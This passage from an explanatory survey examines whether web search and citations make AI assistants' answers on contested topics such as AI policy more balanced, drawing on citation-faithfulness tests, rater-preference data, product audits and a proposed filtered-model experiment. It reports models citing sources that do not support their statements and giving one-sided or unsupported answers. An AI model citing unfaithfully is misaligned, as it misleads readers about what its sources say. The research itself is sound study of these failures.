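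Wallat and colleagues looked for signs of this in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They asked it questions from a collection of real user queries and gave it the five top-ranked passages from Wikipedia. They then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document. They asked the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document for that phrase, even though it gave no useful evidence for it.

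When the altered document was chosen at random, the model cited it in 12 percent of the cases where the phrase reappeared in the answer. The figure rose to 57 percent for documents the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else. So the model often attached a citation because the words matched and the document was on roughly the right subject.

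The evidence is indirect, as the researchers acknowledge. Adding text to a document may change how the model arrives at its answer, and the test doesn't show what happened inside the model. It also covers only one model, from 2024. But the result is a reason to be careful with an answer about AI risk even when all its links lead to relevant pages, since those pages might share only a topic and some wording with the answer.

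A more direct test of whether a citation is faithful is to change the relevant information in the cited document. If the citation is faithful, the model's statement should change too, or the model should rely on something else. For example, a researcher could change the economist's "a fifth" to "a tenth" and see whether the summary changes to match. Arguments are harder to test than numbers, because a model may already know an argument and repeat it even after the researcher removes the page. In that case the model didn't need the page to make the argument, though the page may still have affected how much space the summary gave it.

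### What readers do with a cited answer

Readers can catch a fabricated quotation or a wrong number by opening the links, but this is less useful for detecting slant. In the invented example, a reader who opened both links would soon notice what each summary had left out, because the passages are only three sentences long. Omissions are harder to notice in a real report on AI policy, which might run to a hundred pages. Opening the links also won't reveal an opposing article that the model read but didn't cite.

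He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested how people respond to assistants that cite slanted sources. They recruited 705 American adults for two experiments and built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. Apart from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, one searched only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones. The researchers instructed each bot to convey the matching political outlook. The bots rated political headlines true, false or unverifiable and cited at least three sources where possible. Coloured badges showed whether each source leaned left or right.

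Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after talking to a bot. The table gives the average change in each experiment.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
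| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict changed people's trust about as much as a correct one, despite the citations and badges. The bots were right 80 to 91 percent of the time, so believing them was sensible overall, but participants did not reliably notice the wrong verdicts.

The bots' politics made little difference. In the first experiment, trust in a true headline rose less when both the headline and the bot seemed far from the participant's own views, but there was no such pattern for false headlines. This small effect is good for restoration because it suggests that people will accept accurate information from an assistant they consider slanted, but they may also not discount its mistakes. In the second experiment, participants could choose their bot, and 89 percent of liberals and 64 percent of conservatives chose the one on their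 own side.

Unlike a headline, which is either true or false, a slanted overview of AI policy may contain no false statement for a reader to find. People might also defer less to an assistant on a subject they already know well. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that showing sources is enough to make readers correct an assistant.

In the experiment, the search tool gave the bots machine-written summaries of the articles, along with their dates and URLs. If a summary softens a warning about AI, the bot may never receive the original wording. Its answer will still link to the original article, so readers will blame the article or the bot for a change the summary made.

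### What raters reward

Post-training can teach a model to cite in ways that look balanced, if the people or models that judge its answers reward such citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined how citations affect those judgements, using 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions by 102 researchers and a smaller set of 169. They measured the diversity of an answer's citations as

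$$C_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$. An answer with four citations to four different sources scores 2. If three of the four go to the same source, it scores about 0.81.

In the larger set, people preferred fewer but more diverse citations. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity relative to the rival answer raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Four models acting as judges favoured diversity more strongly, with gains of 5.2 to 7.5 points, although, unlike the human raters, they couldn't open any of the sources.

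These effects are modest correlations from scientific questions. The measure also counts different sources regardless of what they say. An answer citing six articles against AI licensing, each from a different newspaper, would score higher than an answer citing two articles on each side, with one of the four cited three times. A developer who trains on such judgements could end up with a model that cites many different sources that all take the same side. The preference for fewer citations may also lead models to drop the link to a minority view first, since the answer can do without it.

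### Remedies for slanted summaries

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be accurate, but this can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 90 percent higher than with a plain request. With ChatGPT-4o, the number of medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80 out of 100. When Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 (8B) to summarise without bias and preserve the tone, changes of tone fell from 21.9 to 21.0 percent for interviews but rose from 14.5 to 15.2 percent for reviews.

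Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, had a larger effect. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. Developers can make this change when they build on a model, but ordinary users of a chat website usually can't. It also wouldn't necessarily correct a slant, because a model that strongly favours one side's wording might use it more consistently.

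Another remedy is to summarise each source separately before combining the results, so that a long or prominent page can't crowd out the others. Alessa and colleagues tested a related method on single documents. They split a review into three parts, had the model summarise each part to the same length limit, and joined the summaries. With Llama 3 (8B), the average similarity between the summary and the parts of the review rose from 0.843 to 0.910, which suggests better coverage. But the share of summaries that favoured the beginning over the middle rose from 7.0 to 15.1 percent, and changes of tone became slightly more common.

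With separate sources, this method would at least guarantee that the model considers each page. A developer could also keep the separate summaries and let users read them. The model could still introduce slant in the last step, when it chooses which view comes first and which claims to attribute. The two summaries in the invented example could both come from the same pair of fair notes.

Reducing changes of tone can create a slant. For Llama 3 (8B) on reviews, the method that reduced these changes the most, from 14.5 to 13.6 percent, made the model less likely to use negative words. On AI policy, that would weaken warnings more than reassurance, and a developer who saw only the improved score might not notice.

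Listing the pages that the model retrieved but didn't use would help readers spot omissions. The software already records these pages, so the list would be easy to produce. Readers who prefer fewer citations could ignore it, while journalists and auditors could check whether the unused pages came mostly from one side. A short reason beside each page would be less reliable, because the model might invent a respectable one after the fact, much as it can attach a citation to a claim it has already written.

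Such a list can't show how the model treated the pages it did use. To address that, a developer could require the model to name the supporters of every position, give their main reason in their own terms, and keep their most important caveat. A second program could then check whether the summary kept the caveats on both sides. For the invented passages, these rules would preserve both the researcher's uncertainty about larger models and the economist's reliance on one industry. They would not settle whether the tests or the cost estimate should go in the first sentence.

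## Comparing answers with search on and off

Comparing one model's answers to the same contested questions with search on and off directly tests how much search improves the answer a user reads. Studies of queries, rankings or summaries can't show this. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison on AI risk or regulation. The closest ones cover general knowledge and elections.

### The same model, with and without retrieved text

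Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 models the same 200 writing requests on each of 155 topics. The topics included historical events, public figures and disputed subjects such as nuclear weapons. Each model answered from memory, and also with up to 1,000 tokens of text taken from the top 20 Google results. The researchers split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims that meant the same thing, and calculated

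$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. The result works like a count of different claims. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 70 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each, it scores about 2.6.

Without search, the models' answers scored about 940 on average for variety. Retrieved text added about 657, a gain of roughly 70 percent. The web pages were still more varied than any model's answers, with up to 40 Google results per topic scoring at least 3,110, compared with 2,621 for the best model, GPT-5. When Wright and colleagues grouped the topics by country, the groups with more varied search results gained more from retrieval (a correlation of 0.73).

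This result favors search, but more claims don't necessarily mean more viewpoints. An article containing fifty facts about the cost of AI licensing would raise the score without adding a position. The score also pools 200 answers, and the researchers deliberately varied which paragraphs the models received. Some of the extra variety may therefore be between answers, and a user usually reads only one.

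*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a contested question. From July to November 2024, the researchers asked a set of models 573 questions, each in 22 wordings, about candidates' positions, controversies and the integrity of the vote. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro both without internet access and with Google search.

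Cen and colleagues released the models' answers, so other researchers could score them for viewpoint coverage with search on and off. The study's own four research questions concern other matters, such as how answers changed over time and whether they depended on the user's stated identity. Anyone scoring the answers would have to allow for the searching models' different prompt, slightly higher temperature and chance to search repeatedly before answering. With search on or off, the models had to answer in about 100 words, which leaves little room for several positions.

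*MillStone* (2025) places arguments directly in the model's context instead of having the model search for them. It keeps the user's question neutral and measures how far the arguments move the model's stance on issues ranging from drone warfare to school uniforms. Every model tested on the full set kept its stance on some issues even when given one-sided arguments, and some arguments moved a model in the opposite direction. These results are less discouraging for restoration than they seem, because a model can keep its stance and still report the opposing case accurately, which a stance score would miss.

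### Search products on debate questions

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine AI systems as the public used them in August 2025, using 303 questions. The systems included ordinary AI search and "deep research" modes, which search in several rounds and write a long report. 168 of the questions came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public disputes, and the other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

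The researchers split each answer into statements and had GPT-5 label each one as for, against or neutral towards the view in the question. An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side. GPT-5 also checked whether any of the listed sources supported each relevant statement. The table gives the results for six of the systems.

| System | Statements per answer | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements without support |
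|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 69.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 54.7% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 52.7 | 63.1% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 63.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 80.1% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 94.8% | 90.2% |

More than half of each system's answers to debate questions gave only one side, even with the web available. But many of the questions asked for only one side. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a system that replies with a list of reasons is doing what the user requested. GPT-5 deep research gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same debate. A trained slant would favour the same side both times, so deference to the user explains that result better. A neutral question about limits on AI training might well produce fewer one-sided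 answers.

Length also affects the measure. If each statement independently had a 2 percent chance of supporting the neglected side, an answer with 35 statements would include that side about 51 percent of the time, and an answer with 142 statements about 94 percent of the time. The longer answer would pass far more often with the same slant. GPT-5's two modes differ in length by about this much, so the lower figure for deep research may not mean that it treats the two sides more equally.

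The figures for unsupported statements are rough. GPT-5's judgements of support correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on 100 checks). The researchers also left out about 15 percent of the web addresses because they couldn't read the pages, which may have supported some of the statements. The published results also list GPT-5 deep research at exactly 87.5 percent on three different measures, which is odd enough to warrant some caution about its apparent success.

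Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed 366,087 citations that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity made in real use. The data came from a website where people compared answers from two AI search models. News outlets received 9 percent of the citations. Yang rated each outlet's political lean by which party's voters shared its articles on Twitter.

| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
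|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Reuters alone supplied 22.8 percent of the OpenAI models' news citations. If questions about AI produce the same pattern, a few newsrooms' coverage of the dispute could strongly affect what these models report. However, most of the users' questions weren't political, and an outlet's lean is weak evidence of how it covers AI policy.

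In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between the lean or quality of the outlets and the answer users preferred. User ratings would therefore give a developer little warning that a model's citations favour one side.

These counts can't show what search adds, because an answer from memory normally has no citations to compare. Yang acknowledges that they also can't show whether a pattern comes from the model, its queries or the search engine. Models from the same company cited very similar sets of news sites, but that could be because they share training data, a search engine or both.

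### Why comparing two products is not enough

Comparing a product that searches with one that doesn't fails to isolate the effect of search, because such products also differ in their models, post-training and standing instructions. Damião and colleagues, for example, tested Copilot with live web access alongside ChatGPT without it, though their aim was to audit both for political bias.

Measuring what search adds to a product's answers requires running the same product with search on and off. Suppose product A searches and states five of six positions on AI regulation, while product B answers from memory and states three. The difference of two doesn't show how many positions search added, because A might state five from memory, in which case search added none, or only two, in which case it added three.

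Comparing two modes of one product can mislead in the same way if both search the web, as both GPT-5 modes did in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. Neither mode shows what GPT-5 would have answered without search. Finke and Casper gave every model the critical article it was discussing, so they could measure how much models favour the companies that made them, but not whether reading the article had reduced that favouritism.

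### How losses add up

For a view that is absent from the model's memory, search has to succeed several times in a row. The assistant must search ($S$), the results must include a page with the view ($R$), the assistant must open that page ($O$), and the answer must represent the view accurately ($A$). The chance that the view appears is

$$P(S)\,P(R\mid S)\,P(O\mid S,R)\,P(A\mid S,R,O).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". With invented values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the result is

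$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.30.$$

Each step in this illustration succeeds more than half the time, but the view appears in only about 30 percent of the answers. Forcing the assistant to search every time would raise that share only to 34 percent. Loading every result in full would remove the third step and raise the share to 50 percent.

Each rate must be conditional on the steps before it, because the steps are related. Suppose half of all questions mention recent news. For those, the assistant always searches, and the search finds the view 90 percent of the time. For the rest, it searches 20 percent of the time, and a search finds the view only 10 percent of the time. Averaged across all questions, the rates are 60 percent for searching and 50 percent for finding, which multiply to 30 percent. But the assistant finds the view for 46 percent of questions, because it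 searches more often on the questions where a search is more likely to find it.

Even if the assistant treats every page alike, a widely published view is also more likely to appear in its answer than a rarely published one, regardless of the model's slant. In the first illustration, the assistant opens a page with probability 0.6. If five retrieved pages state the view and the assistant decides on each independently, it will open at least one of them 99 percent of the time. This raises the view's chance of appearing from 0.30 to about 0.50.

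Researchers can measure these rates from a log of the assistant's actions, as Xiao and Yu did for the middle steps in their fictional worlds. But the product of the rates covers only views that the model lacks, and doesn't count views that search removes from the answer.

### Fixing the search results

Researchers can study how models use search results by giving every model the same ones. Hagar (2026) did this in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, using six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic and five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. The models could open any of them.

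Hagar scored the first three citations by subtracting the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the number of citations. Every model's citations leaned left on average, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The second figure means about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article in every three citations. The search engine can't have caused this, because every model got the same results in random order. But the articles may have differed in relevance or quality, so the lean doesn't prove a political preference. The models also differed in how many of the ten articles they cited per answer, about seven for Claude models and about three for OpenAI's.

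The main experiment varied one sentence of saved memory about the user. When the sentence said that the user liked a certain publisher, the share of answers that cited that publisher among the first three sources rose by 33 to 39 percentage points. When it said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 54 percent of answers, up from 24 percent, though citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. OpenAI's models never cited it. Anyone comparing answers with search on and off therefore needs to clear the assistant's memory first, or the effect of a saved remark could be mistaken for an effect of search.

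### The missing experiment

None of these studies started with models whose training on AI topics differed in a known way. Tice and colleagues have released a filtered and an unfiltered model that do, including versions with the same post-training. A researcher could ask both models the same questions about AI policy under three conditions:

- no documents
- a balanced set, with one document for each position on a fixed list
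- a one-sided set of the same length, with half of these sets arguing for limits on AI and half against

The models can handle 16,384 tokens at once, so six extracts of 1,500 tokens would fit easily. Judges would score each answer on its coverage of viewpoints, without knowing which model had written it.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the answers a model readily gives from those it gives only when pressed. To help draw the same distinction here, the researcher could ask each question plainly and then ask for other views. If the filtered model states the case for licensing only after the second request, it still has the argument but doesn't produce it unprompted. If it can't state the case at all, the filter probably removed the knowledge.

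Let $G_0$ be the unfiltered model's coverage minus the filtered model's coverage without documents, and $G_D$ the same gap with documents. The share of the gap closed is

$$1 - \frac{G_D}{G_0}.$$

These invented results show how the measure behaves:

| Documents | Unfiltered model's coverage | Filtered model's coverage | Gap (points) | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 30 | |
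| Balanced, first possible result | 85% | 76% | 9 | 70% |
| Balanced, second possible result | 85% | 55% | 30 | 0% |
| One-sided | 60% | 25% | 35 | −17% |

In the first possible result, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 9, so the documents close 70 percent of it (1 − 9/30). In the second, both models gain 15 points, so the filtered model is still 30 points behind and the documents haven't reduced the difference that training made. A researcher who tested only the filtered model would see its coverage rise from 40 to 55 percent and might wrongly conclude that retrieval was undoing the filter.

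The one-sided set tests whether training protects a model from a bad search. The unfiltered model might supply some of the missing positions from its training, which the filtered model is less able to do. The gap between the models could then widen, as in the last row, and the share of the gap closed by search would be negative.

The share can mislead by itself. If poor documents reduced both models to 20 percent coverage, the gap would close completely but users would be worse off, so the researcher must report the coverage scores too. Both models might also reach 100 percent by copying a set of documents that contains every position. Leaving a position or two out of some balanced sets would show whether the models can add any themselves. If the original gap is only a few points, chance could produce almost any share. The gap may be small because the filtered model's post-training conversations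 could have mentioned AI.

Each model comes from a single training run, so the experiment would need repeating with other models to show that its result is general. It would also test only how the models read documents the researcher supplies. Models with 6.9 billion parameters can't represent the most capable search agents, which plan several searches and compare many pages. Larger or newer models could do better or worse. In the tests by Wright and colleagues, larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Finke and Casper found that, at each of the four companies with a loyalty effect, the newest model showed the weakest effect, although newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

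### What a developer could test

A developer can run the comparison on its own assistant by asking the same questions about AI policy with search off, with the model free to search, with a search forced every time, and with a fixed set of results that includes every position on the list. The model, instructions and length limit would stay the same. The developer would need to repeat each question many times, because answers vary by chance, and should run the live searches on the same day, because the news changes.

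Suppose the model covers 40 percent of the positions with search off, 48 percent when it chooses whether to search, 52 percent when it is forced to search, and 76 percent when it also gets better results. Forcing a search adds only 4 points, while better results add another 24, so the developer should work on the queries and the search engine first. The model loses the remaining 24 points after the results arrive, when it chooses pages and writes its answer.

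The developer may also have versions of the model from before and after a change to its training text. Anthropic, for instance, added its stories about well-behaved AI after pretraining, so it could run all four tests on versions with and without them. Outsiders can switch search on and off, but they usually can't get both versions of a commercial model, so they can't measure how much of a trained difference search removes.
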